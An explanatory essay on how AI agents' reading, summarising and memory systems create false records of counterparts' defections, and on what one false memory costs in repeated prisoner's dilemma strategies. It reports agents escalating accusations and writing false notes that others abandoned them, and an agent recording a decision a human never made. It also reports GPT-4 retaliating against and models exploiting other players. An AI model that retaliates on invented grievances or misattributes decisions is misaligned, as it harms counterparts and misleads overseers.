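Many of the models Andon Labs tested drifted into grandiose language. The tendency seemed to grow as agents read their own messages and those of other agents. In extreme cases, everything appeared so urgent that the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Claude 3.5 Haiku's emails about its missing goods, which Backlund and Petersson published, got worse in much the same way.

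In the safety report's most striking example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was acting as chief executive of a vending business. Customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled manually, but the staff weren't responding. After about half an hour, the agent described the lack of response as "VERIFIED permanent" and declared its customer operations destroyed. It also created many notes and tasks in the same style. If the agent later relied on those notes, it would read that Andon Labs had abandoned it, when the staff had only been away for a while. An agent can thus form a false memory of a counterpart by exaggerating something it observed correctly.

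Andon Labs doesn't report that this agent punished anyone, and it found no agent whose power-seeking actions matched its rhetoric. But the language was often most grandiose when agents wrote to each other. Backlund tried to calm Claudius down, but another agent might have answered the same accusations with accusations of its own.

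## Where false histories come from: reading, summarising, storing and retrieving

A roaster emails the café's buying agent an offer of "10% off if you order by Friday." The agent orders the following Monday, and the roaster charges the full price. That price is consistent with the offer, but if the agent no longer has the words "if you order by Friday" when the invoice arrives, it will think the roaster has broken a promise.

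Lost text doesn't always produce a grievance. Suppose the agent had ordered on Thursday and the roaster had charged the full price anyway. That would be a real defection, and an agent that had lost the entire offer would pay the invoice without noticing. The effect of an error depends on which words disappear and on what the roaster actually did:

| What the agent has on record | Ordered Monday, charged full price | Ordered Thursday, charged full price |
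|---|---|---|
| "10% off if you order by Friday" | No complaint | Justified complaint |
| "10% off" | Invented defection | Justified complaint |
| Nothing about a discount | No complaint | Hidden defection |

An agent can retaliate without justification if its history includes a defection that never happened, and it will misplace its trust if the history leaves out a real one. The two vending incidents show that agents sometimes accuse a counterpart of things it didn't do, but they don't show how often this happens or at which step the history usually goes wrong. Several experiments have tested the steps separately, though hardly any of them involved a counterpart who could keep or break a promise.

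### Reading a record that is all there

The model may misread the email even when the whole text is in its context window, for example by overlooking the deadline or getting the date of its own order wrong.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested whether models playing the prisoner's dilemma understood the history in their prompts, which they said earlier experimenters had simply assumed. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played three games of 100 rounds against an opponent that moved at random. In every round, the experimenters also asked the model questions with known answers. Some were about the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player could get, and others were about the history, such as which move a player had made in round 5 or how many points each side had so far.

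The models answered most types of question with an accuracy between 0.8 and 1.0. Llama 2 did badly when an early version of the prompt left it to add up the points from the log, but its accuracy became almost perfect once Fontana and colleagues put the totals into the prompt. Many grievances depend on counts, so an agent might read every delivery date correctly and still wrongly conclude that a roaster has been late five times.

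All three models are now obsolete, and their scores come from a prompt that the experimenters had revised until Llama 2 answered well. In newer tournaments, Payne and Alloui-Cros had the impression that models very rarely misstated the history, but they did not measure how often this happened. They had a sample of 3,195 rationales coded for whether the model considered the length of the game and whether it considered its opponent's strategy, but not for whether it got the history right.

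One rationale that they print for a different purpose contains a mistake of this sort. Seven rounds into a match, Claude 3 Haiku wrote that its opponent had defected four times and cooperated twice. It then wrote that the opponent had cooperated in three of the past four rounds. Both counts can't be right, and if the second is correct, the model had failed to credit its opponent with at least one cooperative move. It went on to defect. (The opponent was moving at random, so defecting was a sensible choice anyway.)

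A one-line offer is easier to read than a log of 100 rounds, and current models would seldom misread it if it appeared alone, but it usually appears with other text. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on condensing agents' histories, cites earlier measurements in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the input still contained all the relevant information.

### When the oldest text drops out

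Some software shortens a long history by deleting the oldest part. Experimenters often do the same to a game log, and Fontana and colleagues tested the effect by having Llama 2 play against an opponent that always defected. Within five to ten rounds the model was defecting too, whether it saw the full history or only the last ten rounds. It continued to defect when it saw only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it drifted back towards cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50.

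The size of the window did not change how Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had a bias towards cooperation and trouble drawing conclusions from long prompts. The longer record therefore made Llama 2 too trusting rather than too suspicious.

Some experiments still use short windows. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), models play 30 rounds and see only the latest ten, so a model choosing its last move has no record of the first 19. Payne and Alloui-Cros showed their models at most 20 past moves in matches that could last 30 rounds.

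Cutting old entries from a log usually hides defections, but it can also change who seems to have started a quarrel. Suppose an agent defects in round 5 against a counterpart that plays tit-for-tat. The counterpart defects in response in round 6, and both sides cooperate from round 7. When the agent chooses its move in round 16, a ten-round window shows it rounds 6 to 15. The window includes the counterpart's defection but not the agent's earlier one, so the counterpart appears to have defected without cause, even though every entry shown is correct.

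The same thing can happen with emails. The roaster's offer from Tuesday may be gone while the agent's reply from Wednesday, "Thanks, we'll take the 10%", is still there. The agent then has written evidence of a discount but not of its deadline. If the entire exchange had dropped out, the agent would have no reason to expect a discount.

### When the condition comes later

The roaster might also have sent two emails, with "10% off" in one and "that's for orders by Friday" in the next. Models handle information worse when it arrives in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions for six kinds of programming and writing task into pieces. A simulated user gave the model at most one piece per turn. One instruction was an arithmetic problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. The first message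 revealed only that he was getting ready for a snowball fight, and later ones added that he makes 20 an hour and that two melt every 15 minutes.

The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was 90% when a model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it received the instruction piece by piece. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations, so length can't be the whole explanation. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed at missing details, proposed a full answer too early, and then relied on that answer after the missing details arrived. A buying agent with this habit would read "10% off", draft an order at the reduced price, and keep expecting that price after reading about Friday.

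The experiment measured whether models completed a task, not what they remembered. A model that gets the snowball sum wrong may have forgotten the melting, or remembered it and miscalculated. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough and fail because they misunderstand what users intend.

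Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) write in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models have the problem, so it has persisted beyond the models in the original experiment. They also show that training can remove most of it. They trained small models to imitate the answers those same models gave to complete instructions, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

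### What a summary drops

A summary of limited length must eventually lose information. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly tosses a coin and summarises the results. After *n* tosses there are 2ⁿ possible histories, but a summary of *b* bits can take only 2ᵇ forms. Once *n* is larger than *b*, at least two histories must share the same summary, and an agent that has only the summary can't tell which happened. Summarising an earlier summary loses more information.

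A good summary leaves out minor details but keeps whatever will matter to the agent later. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined what recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, keep in their summaries. In one test, the agent had to rebuild a piece of software without copying the original, using the internet, or merely wrapping the original in new code. These three rules against cheating appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, and the tenth left out about two.

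They also found that in real sessions between programmers and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

This pattern could hurt the roaster. "10% off" resembles a description of what to build, since it tells the agent what it will get, and "if you order by Friday" resembles a restriction. A summariser that treats a supplier's email like a programmer's instructions will record the discount and drop the deadline. If the agent then orders after Friday and is charged full price, it may wrongly conclude that the supplier broke a promise. This is an analogy, because Salle and colleagues didn't test commercial emails.

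Their results also suggest that developers could easily overlook the loss. For the two models with windows of a million tokens, task scores hardly depended on how early the software began to condense the history. The agents could recover most of what a summary had dropped by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the history being condensed. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the length and content of summaries also become less stable as the history grows, so the same software might keep the deadline in one summary and omit it from another.

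### What a summary adds

A summary can also contain things that nobody said. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 sets of instructions that widely used agent systems give to their summarisers, and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. A summariser given such instructions has to make plans, which the agent later reads alongside the facts.

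Min and Chen ran an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in simulated apps. A separate model then checked 26,881 summary entries against the apps' outputs and the previous summary. It found no source for 17.9% of them. The rate was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 21.0% for decisions and 67.7% for open tasks.

These figures count content with no source in an app's output, which can include sensible plans and details from the user's own instructions as well as falsehoods. Min and Chen describe the figures as upper bounds. The low figure for identifiers is reassuring because it suggests that a current model seldom makes up plain details when it condenses a history.

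The plans can still do harm. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. Fifteen of those entries had changed the meaning of a constraint. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Only three entries contradicted something an app had reported.

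In the café's case, a summariser might add the entry "Next: claim the agreed 10% from the roaster". Although this is a plan, it implies an agreement without a deadline, and an agent that carries it out will send a demand the roaster has good reason to refuse. Such an entry may not last long, since only about a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary. But each summary contained about four, most of them new, and acting once on a false one is enough to start a dispute.

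### The missing collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked models to describe short animations in which a car hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the study collected 20 summaries of two clips from ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Nineteen didn't mention the collision. Some described erratic driving that the clips didn't show.

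These summaries left out a serious harm and included misconduct that had not happened. However, they are weak evidence about agents that condense text. A model may have left out the collision because it failed to recognise it, and the sample was small and used a single prompt.

The second half of the study bears more directly on disputes because it tested how a wrong summary affects someone who saw the event. The researchers showed 331 people one of the clips and, a day or two later, gave them a summary that named either the correct road sign or the wrong one. Asked to choose between two answers, 83.6% of those who read the correct summary remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the wrong one. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that people were just as easily misled when they knew that an AI had written the text.

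The researchers put in the wrong sign themselves, so the figures measure the effect of an error, not how often models make one. But they cast doubt on the obvious safeguard of asking someone who read the original message. The café's manager may have read the roaster's email on Tuesday and the agent's faulty summary a day or two later. If the agent then asks what the roaster offered, the manager may sincerely but wrongly confirm that there was no deadline.

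### Notes about who agreed to what

A stored note can also attribute a decision to someone who never made it. Philip Ward, who uses teams of agents to write software, describes a case in *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (2026). While reading an agent's reasoning as it worked, Ward saw a line close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had not decided this and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had written the claim into the documents that all the agents share. When Ward objected, the agent couldn't tell where the claim had come from, and it corrected the document.

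Ward says that this has happened a few times. He says it happens because models tend to describe projects as collaborations, with phrases such as "you approved", and because later agents don't question a decision if a human supposedly made it. This is one person's recollection, without published logs, and the agent obeyed the false note and punished nobody. But a similar note about a counterpart could easily start a quarrel. For instance, the buying agent might propose a discount, get no answer, and record that the roaster had agreed to it.

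Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured almost exactly this error. They wrote long conversations between an AI assistant and 20 fictional users, along with a list of the facts that a memory system should store. In some conversations the assistant brings up a plausible but false detail and the user neither confirms nor denies it. A reliable system would leave such details out. The table gives the results for six memory systems on the shorter version of the test, in per cent:

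| System | Facts captured | Unconfirmed details stored | Updates missed | Answers wrong | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 55.1 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 44.3 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 74.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 48.2 | 82.5 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 19.2 | 94.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 52.3 | 21.9 | 22.6 |

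MemOS captured the most facts but also stored more than half of the unconfirmed details, which only the assistant had mentioned. Memobase stored the fewest unconfirmed details but also captured the fewest facts. In the longer version, Chen, Niu and colleagues padded each user's history with irrelevant conversation to about a million tokens. MemOS then stored 71% of the unconfirmed details, while Mem0's share of facts captured fell from 42.9% to 3.2%.

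A buying agent's memory system may record promises the roaster never made if it stores too much, or lose the record of promises the roaster later breaks if it stores too little.

### Offers that no longer stand

Suppose the roaster withdraws the offer on Wednesday, before the café has ordered, because the price of beans has gone up. The agent orders on Thursday and pays the full price. If a search of its memory returns Tuesday's offer but not Wednesday's withdrawal, the agent will accuse the roaster of breaking a promise that no longer existed. The error can also favour the roaster. If the roaster had raised the discount to 15% on Wednesday and then given only 10%, an agent that remembered only Tuesday's email would think it had been treated fairly.

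HaluMem tests whether systems record such changes. The systems made wrong updates at most about 1% of the time, but they missed between 37% and 94% of the updates they should have made. These figures overstate the danger to the roaster, because Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute most of the missed updates to facts that the system had never stored. An agent that recorded neither the offer nor the withdrawal has no grievance. The danger arises when an agent stores the offer but misses the withdrawal, and the published rates don't measure that case separately.

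In the last stage of the test, the researchers retrieved the 20 most relevant entries for each question and gave them to GPT-4o. It answered between 15% and 30% of the questions wrongly and couldn't answer another 18% to 35%, depending on the memory system. A current model would probably make better use of the same 20 entries, but it couldn't recover a fact that the system had failed to store.

HaluMem scores storing, updating and answering separately but does not score retrieval, so a wrong answer at this stage is weak evidence about the search itself. Its designers considered retrieval unlikely to introduce false content, but in the roaster's case, retrieving a genuine, outdated email is enough to cause the harm. The test also uses facts about users' own jobs, health and tastes, so error rates for promises between businesses could be quite different.

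### Two kinds of error, one score

Most of these tests don't separate errors that would lead an agent to imagine a defection from errors that would lead it to overlook one. HaluMem comes closest, by counting wrong and missing answers separately. An agent that can't recall an offer is more likely to overlook a defection than to imagine one. But a wrong answer can lead to either mistake, depending on whether it overstates or understates what was promised.

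Two models with the same accuracy score can lead an agent to behave very differently. If a counterpart cooperates in 95 rounds out of 100 and defects in five, a model that always reports cooperation is right 95% of the time. So is a model that recognises all five defections but also reports five of the cooperative moves as defections. An agent playing tit-for-tat would never retaliate if it relied on the first model's reports, but would retaliate ten times if it relied on the second's, including five times when the counterpart had cooperated.

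To tell these models apart, an experimenter needs to know how often each one reports cooperation as defection and how often it reports defection as cooperation. The questions that Fontana and colleagues asked in 2024 could have supplied both rates. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has only two possible moves, so any wrong move a model reports for its opponent is one of these two errors. The paper gives the accuracy for each type of question but doesn't count the two errors separately.

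## What one misremembered move costs in a repeated game

Retaliating five times in 100 rounds for defections that never happened would do limited harm if the counterpart ignored it. But a counterpart that plays tit-for-tat defects in response, which gives the first agent a real defection to punish. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s, usually calling it noise.

### One error

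Suppose the café's agent and the roaster's agent trade once a month. Both play tit-for-tat and score by the standard points. They cooperate in the first two rounds. Then the café's agent misremembers the roaster's second move as a defection. Neither agent makes any other mistake.

| Round | Café | Roaster | Points (café, roaster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
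| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

They repeat this pattern for as long as they trade. Each side now gets 5 points every two rounds, an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3. Over 100 rounds, the one bad memory reduces each side's total by 49 points, from 300 to 251.

The false memory affects only one decision, the café's in round 3. From then on, both agents remember everything correctly and retaliate only for defections that took place. Correcting the café's agent about round 2 in round 5 would make no difference, because tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's move in the previous round.

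### Errors that keep coming

A real agent would go on making mistakes. Let *e* be the recall error rate, and assume for now that it is the same for both agents and for both kinds of move. Let *c* be the chance that an agent cooperates in a given round. Its counterpart will cooperate in the next round if it correctly remembers a cooperative move, or if it misremembers a defection as cooperation:

next *c* = (1 − *e*)*c* + *e*(1 − *c*)

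Subtracting ½ from both sides gives:

next *c* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*c* − ½)

So every round multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2*e*. If both agents start by cooperating, each agent's chance of cooperating *n* rounds later is ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ, which approaches ½ for any *e* between 0 and 1. If only the café's agent makes mistakes, the limit is the same, but the distance shrinks every second round instead of every round because the roaster's agent copies accurately.

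Each agent's next move depends only on the other's last move and on an independent chance of error. Across many such games, one agent's move in a given round is therefore independent of the other's move in that round. In the long run each of the four outcomes has a probability of one quarter, and the average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same formula for two tit-for-tat players who make errors.

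This is worse than the 2.5 points of an alternating quarrel because a second error can make both agents defect. This happens if the agent whose turn it is to cooperate remembers an offence that didn't happen. Each agent then gets 1 point per round until another error interrupts them. An equally likely error is for the agent whose turn it is to retaliate to forget the offence, and then cooperation resumes.

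The error rate affects only how long cooperation takes to decline, not the final average. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of cooperation falls to 75% after about 34 rounds, and with a rate of 0.1% this takes about 346 rounds. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". A better memory still helps if the two parties will trade only twenty times, but in a very long relationship it mostly postpones the damage.

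The result changes if the two kinds of recall error have different rates, as they probably do in real memory systems. Let *a* be the chance of remembering cooperation as defection, and *f* the chance of remembering defection as cooperation. The same reasoning gives a long-run cooperation rate of *f*/(*a* + *f*). If both rates are 1%, the agents cooperate 50% of the time, as before. If an engineer then improves the agents' memory for defections, so that *f* falls to 0.1% while *a* stays at 1%, cooperation falls to 9% and the average score falls from 2.25 points to 1.26. The agents make fewer mistakes but do much worse, because retaliation ends only when an agent remembers a defection as cooperation. If *f* is zero, they end up defecting forever.

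All this assumes that both sides play tit-for-tat. The best evidence on a mix of strategies comes from the tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous, in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the surviving code for all 63 entries running again. Tit-for-tat won, as it had originally. When they gave every move a 1% chance of flipping between cooperation and defection, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. One entry that now beat it had special rules for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection.

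Knight and colleagues point out that this is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them. Their noise also changes the move itself, not the memory of it. Between two tit-for-tat players, the sequence of moves is the same either way. If the café defects in round 3 because its payment software failed, the table above does not change.

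### Forgiving never, and forgiving sometimes

A player who never forgives cooperates until it remembers a single defection, and then defects for good. Two such players keep cooperating only if every recollection on both sides is correct. If each recollection is wrong with probability *e*, the chance that they get through *n* rounds without a false memory of defection is (1 − *e*)²ⁿ. With *e* at 1% and 100 rounds, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, the first false memory comes after about 50 rounds. The other player soon sees a real defection and stops cooperating as well, and each then gets 1 point per round.

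Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it lets some defections pass. In the version that Boerlijst and colleagues describe, it retaliates for two thirds of them and forgives the rest at random. To see what this does to recall errors, let *g* be the share of remembered defections that the player forgives. If the counterpart really cooperated, the player defects only when it both misremembers and fails to forgive, so it cooperates with probability

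1 − *e*(1 − *g*)

If the counterpart really defected, the player cooperates when it forgives, or when it would not have forgiven but misremembers the defection as cooperation:

*g* + *e*(1 − *g*)

Two generous players therefore settle at a cooperation rate of

*c* = (*g* + *e*(1 − *g*)) / (*g* + 2*e*(1 − *g*))

With *g* at one third, this simplifies to (1 + 2*e*)/(1 + 4*e*). At an error rate of 1%, it is 1.02/1.04, or 98.1%, and the players average 2.98 points. Setting *g* to zero gives 50%, the same as ordinary tit-for-tat.

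Generosity works because it shortens quarrels. Each retaliation has a two-thirds chance of provoking another, so a quarrel contains three defections on average before a player forgives one. Under strict tit-for-tat, it would continue until the next error. Even a little generosity gives most of the benefit. Players who forgive only one defection in ten still cooperate in 92% of rounds.

Computer simulations support the algebra. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma*, cites 1992 work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which strategies competed under random error and a generous version of tit-for-tat eventually replaced the original. Peter Kollock's 1993 simulations are closer to the case of a false memory, because players could misperceive what the other had contributed. *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996) summarises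 Kollock's claim that a forgiving strategy does better than "an eye for an eye" under these conditions.

In a mixed field, though, the most cooperative player doesn't necessarily win. The 63 entries in the noisy tournament that Knight and colleagues ran included both exploitative strategies and exploitable ones. The winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than the average entry, and tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%.

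### A false entry that stays on file

In these models a player looks back only one round, so each false memory can mislead it only once. But an agent that falsely writes "roaster failed to deliver" in its notes may read that line before every decision for months, and it could be misled each time.

Suppose an agent defects whenever its notes show a defection in the last *k* rounds. Its counterpart always cooperates, whatever the agent does. In each round there is a 1% chance that the agent records a defection by mistake. The agent then has a false grievance in any round where at least one of the last *k* entries is wrong, which has a probability of

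1 − 0.99ᵏ

With a memory of *k* rounds, the agent punishes a perfectly honest counterpart 1% of the time for *k* = 1, about 10% for *k* = 10, and 55% for *k* = 80. It records false defections at the same rate in every case, and most people would consider that rate good. The only difference is how long the agent holds each false defection against the counterpart.

Few counterparts would put up with that. If the roaster plays tit-for-tat, a two-round memory in the café's agent is enough to end cooperation permanently. The agent records a false defection for round 2 and defects in round 3. In round 4 the false entry is still within its memory, so it defects again, and the roaster defects too, in response to round 3. The café's agent records that real defection and defects in rounds 5 and 6 because of it. The roaster answers each of these with another defection, which the agent also records.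 Both sides therefore defect from round 4 onwards, although only one error has occurred.

In round 10, deleting the false entry would not end the quarrel, because the notes would still correctly record defections in rounds 8 and 9. To restore cooperation, the agent would also have to recognise that the roaster had defected because of what the café did in round 3.

Generosity also helps less here. If the agent rereads its notes each round and forgives a third of the time, the 80-round agent facing the patient counterpart still punishes it in about 37% of rounds. Letting grievances expire sooner works better against false entries, but the agent then also forgets sooner when a supplier really cheated.

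### Why contrition doesn't repair a false memory

People often end a quarrel by admitting fault. The equivalent strategy is contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues trace to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. It gives each player a good or bad standing. A player who cooperates is always in good standing afterwards. A player who defects is in bad standing afterwards, unless it was in good standing and its counterpart was in bad standing. A player using this strategy cooperates unless it is in good standing and its counterpart is in bad standing.

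Suppose the café's agent chooses to pay in round 3 but its software fails. The agent identifies this as a defection without cause, which puts it in bad standing. In round 4 it cooperates, while the roaster defects and keeps its good standing because the café provoked it. The café's agent treats the roaster's defection as justified and does not retaliate. By round 5 both are in good standing again and go back to cooperating. Each side loses one point because of the accident.

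This makes contrite tit-for-tat a very stable strategy when players sometimes make the wrong move. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd (1989) showed that a modified tit-for-tat can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everybody uses it, no rare alternative does better. Mistakes matter to the proof because they make every situation come up sooner or later. A strategy that handles an unusual situation badly therefore scores worse, whereas without mistakes the situation might never arise. But Boyd found that always defecting is stable too, so mistakes don't guarantee that cooperation will win.

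Now suppose that the café's payment went through and that its agent misremembers the roaster's move in round 2. The moves and the two agents' views of them are then as follows:

| Round | Café | Roaster | As the café's agent sees it | As the roaster's agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | The roaster cheated | Nothing is wrong |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | Fair punishment | The café cheated |
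| 4 | cooperates | defects | The roaster cheated again | Fair punishment |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | Fair punishment | The café cheated again |

The moves and the average of 2.5 points are the same as in the quarrel between two ordinary tit-for-tat players. Contrition doesn't help because it works only if the guilty agent's memory shows that it was at fault, and the café agent's memory shows that it was the victim. The roaster agent's memory shows the same about itself, correctly. Both agents follow the rules for good and bad standing perfectly, but they apply them to different histories.

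A related strategy, Remorse, does even worse. It cooperates if it is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round. Boerlijst and colleagues show that after one misperception, two Remorse players fall into a cycle that includes rounds of mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, they average 1.75 points per round.

Game theorists' advice about noise depends on which kind of noise they had in mind. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recommend generosity when the other players have not adapted to noise, and contrition when they have, because contrition restores cooperation even faster. They define noise as random errors "in implementing a choice", so their advice about contrition addresses a different fault from an agent's unreliable memory.

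Contrition also requires an agent to remember more than tit-for-tat does. If two players have been taking turns to defect, only the one who started is in the wrong, and Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no fixed number of past moves is always enough to identify that player. The agent therefore has to store each player's standing separately. If it loses that record, or a summary gets it wrong, a ten-round log may not be enough to correct it.

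### A strategy that recovers without an apology

Some strategies recover from a false memory because their moves don't depend on who was at fault. The best known is Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that Pavlov did unexpectedly well in simulations.

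If the café's agent misremembers round 2 as one in which the moves differed, it defects in round 3 while the roaster cooperates. Because their moves in round 3 differed, both defect in round 4. Those moves match, so both cooperate from round 5 onwards. The same thing happens if an agent misremembers its own move. Over the two disrupted rounds, the café's agent gets 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as it would have had from cooperating. The roaster gets 0 + 1 = 1 point, so it loses five points even though the café's agent made the mistake.

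Pavlov's weakness is that it goes back to cooperating after any round in which both players defected. Against a player who always defects, it therefore cooperates every second round. The defector alternates between 5 points and 1, averaging 3, while Pavlov averages half a point. The defector does as well as it would under mutual cooperation.

Boerlijst and colleagues propose a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, which waits for two rounds of mutual defection before it cooperates again. Like Pavlov, it recovers from a misperception, but one round later. A player who always defects can exploit it only every third round and averages 2.33 points a round, so defecting no longer scores as well as cooperating. By their formula, with the standard points, the strategy is evolutionarily stable if the chance of another round is above about 62%.

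These strategies suit software because they need almost no memory and no judgement about blame. But they restore cooperation only if the counterpart uses a compatible rule. Pavlov's second defection is a signal to resume cooperation, and the café can't count on the roaster reading it that way. How language models respond to a defection is a separate, empirical question.

### What forgiveness costs

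Generous tit-for-tat doesn't require the other player to follow any particular convention, but the forgiveness intended for honest players also benefits real cheats. With the standard payoffs, it forgives one third of defections, which is the most it can forgive without making cheating profitable.

Suppose there are no recall errors, and a counterpart that has been cooperating defects once and then goes back to cooperation. It gains 2 points immediately, getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, which costs the cheat 3 points. With δ again as the chance of another round, the defection doesn't pay as long as

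3δ(1 − *g*) ≥ 2

When another round is almost certain, this means *g* can be at most one third. The limit falls to about 26% when δ is 0.9, and to zero when δ is two thirds. An agent should therefore be less forgiving as a contract nears its end. Recall errors increase the need for forgiveness, but they also lower the limit slightly, because they make the agent treat cooperation and defection more alike. With an error rate of 1% in a very long game, the limit is about 32%.

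Molander found that a player can add some generosity without running the risk of exploitation, in the sense that the other side can't gain by cheating. The generous player can still lose if the other side cheats anyway. The table compares an honest relationship, in which both sides forgive equally often and misremember 1% of moves, with one in which a cheat defects every second round. The figures for the cheat leave out recall errors.

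| Share of defections forgiven | Average in an honest relationship | Forgiver's average against the cheat | Cheat's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| One in ten | 2.92 | 2.40 | 2.65 |
| One in three | 2.98 | 2.17 | 3.00 |
| One in two | 2.99 | 2.00 | 3.25 |

At one in three, the cheat scores the same as an honest player would, so it has no reason to stop, while its victim gets 2.17 points instead of nearly 3. At one in two, the cheat scores more by cheating than by playing honestly.

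Forgiving one time in ten achieves most of the gain from forgiveness. Going from one in ten to one in three adds only 0.06 points in an honest relationship and loses 0.23 against the cheat. If more than about a fifth of an agent's counterparts cheated in this way, and the rest were as forgiving as the agent, one in ten would be the better choice. About a quarter of the suppliers in E-Commerce Bench cheat, although they don't follow this pattern. With a higher error rate, the agent would need to forgive more.

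Boerlijst and colleagues note that generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov both do very badly in a population of defectors, and need a stricter strategy to drive the defectors out first. In the 1992 simulations, strategies close to constant defection spread first. A strategy close to strict tit-for-tat then replaced them, and generous tit-for-tat took over only after that. An agent entering a market full of cheats may therefore do better to start strict and become more forgiving once it has found counterparts who cooperate.

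## How models respond to a single recorded defection

Tit-for-tat and Pavlov follow fixed rules, so their reaction to a false memory is predictable. Language models have no such published rule, so an experimenter has to test whether a model punishes a recorded defection by comparing its behavior with that record to its behavior with a clean one. The comparison is needed because some models defect against everybody. Their defections aren't retaliation, and a false memory hardly changes how they treat a counterpart.

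### GPT-4 against a player that defected once

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the number of rounds stated in advance. Mutual cooperation paid 8 points each and mutual defection 5 each. If only one player defected, it got 10 points and the other got none. The options had the neutral names F and J, and before each round the model received every earlier move and score. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

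GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in every later round. The version of the study Akata and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 covers five models, all long since replaced. It also includes a program that always cooperated, which provides the record without defections needed for comparison. The table shows the share of rounds in which each model defected.

| Model | Against a player that always cooperated | Against a player that defected once |
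|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% |

Only GPT-4 punished the defection. Claude 2 defected about as much against the player that always cooperated as against the one that had defected. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 exploited the cooperator and treated the defector much better, so a false memory of defection might have protected that model's counterpart.

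GPT-4's later defections may have been partly motivated by profit. The program never retaliated, so each later defection earned GPT-4 10 points instead of 8. It finished with 90 points and would have had 72 if it had cooperated from round 2 on. When the experimenters told it in advance exactly how the program would behave, it defected in all ten rounds. They also acknowledge that a known final round gives a player a reason to defect throughout. But GPT-4 never defected against the player that always cooperated, although it had the same opportunity to profit. The defection in round 1 therefore triggered its later ones, even if the extra points helped to sustain them.

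Changing the labels, the order of the options or the currency rarely made GPT-4 more forgiving. But when told in the prompt that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3.

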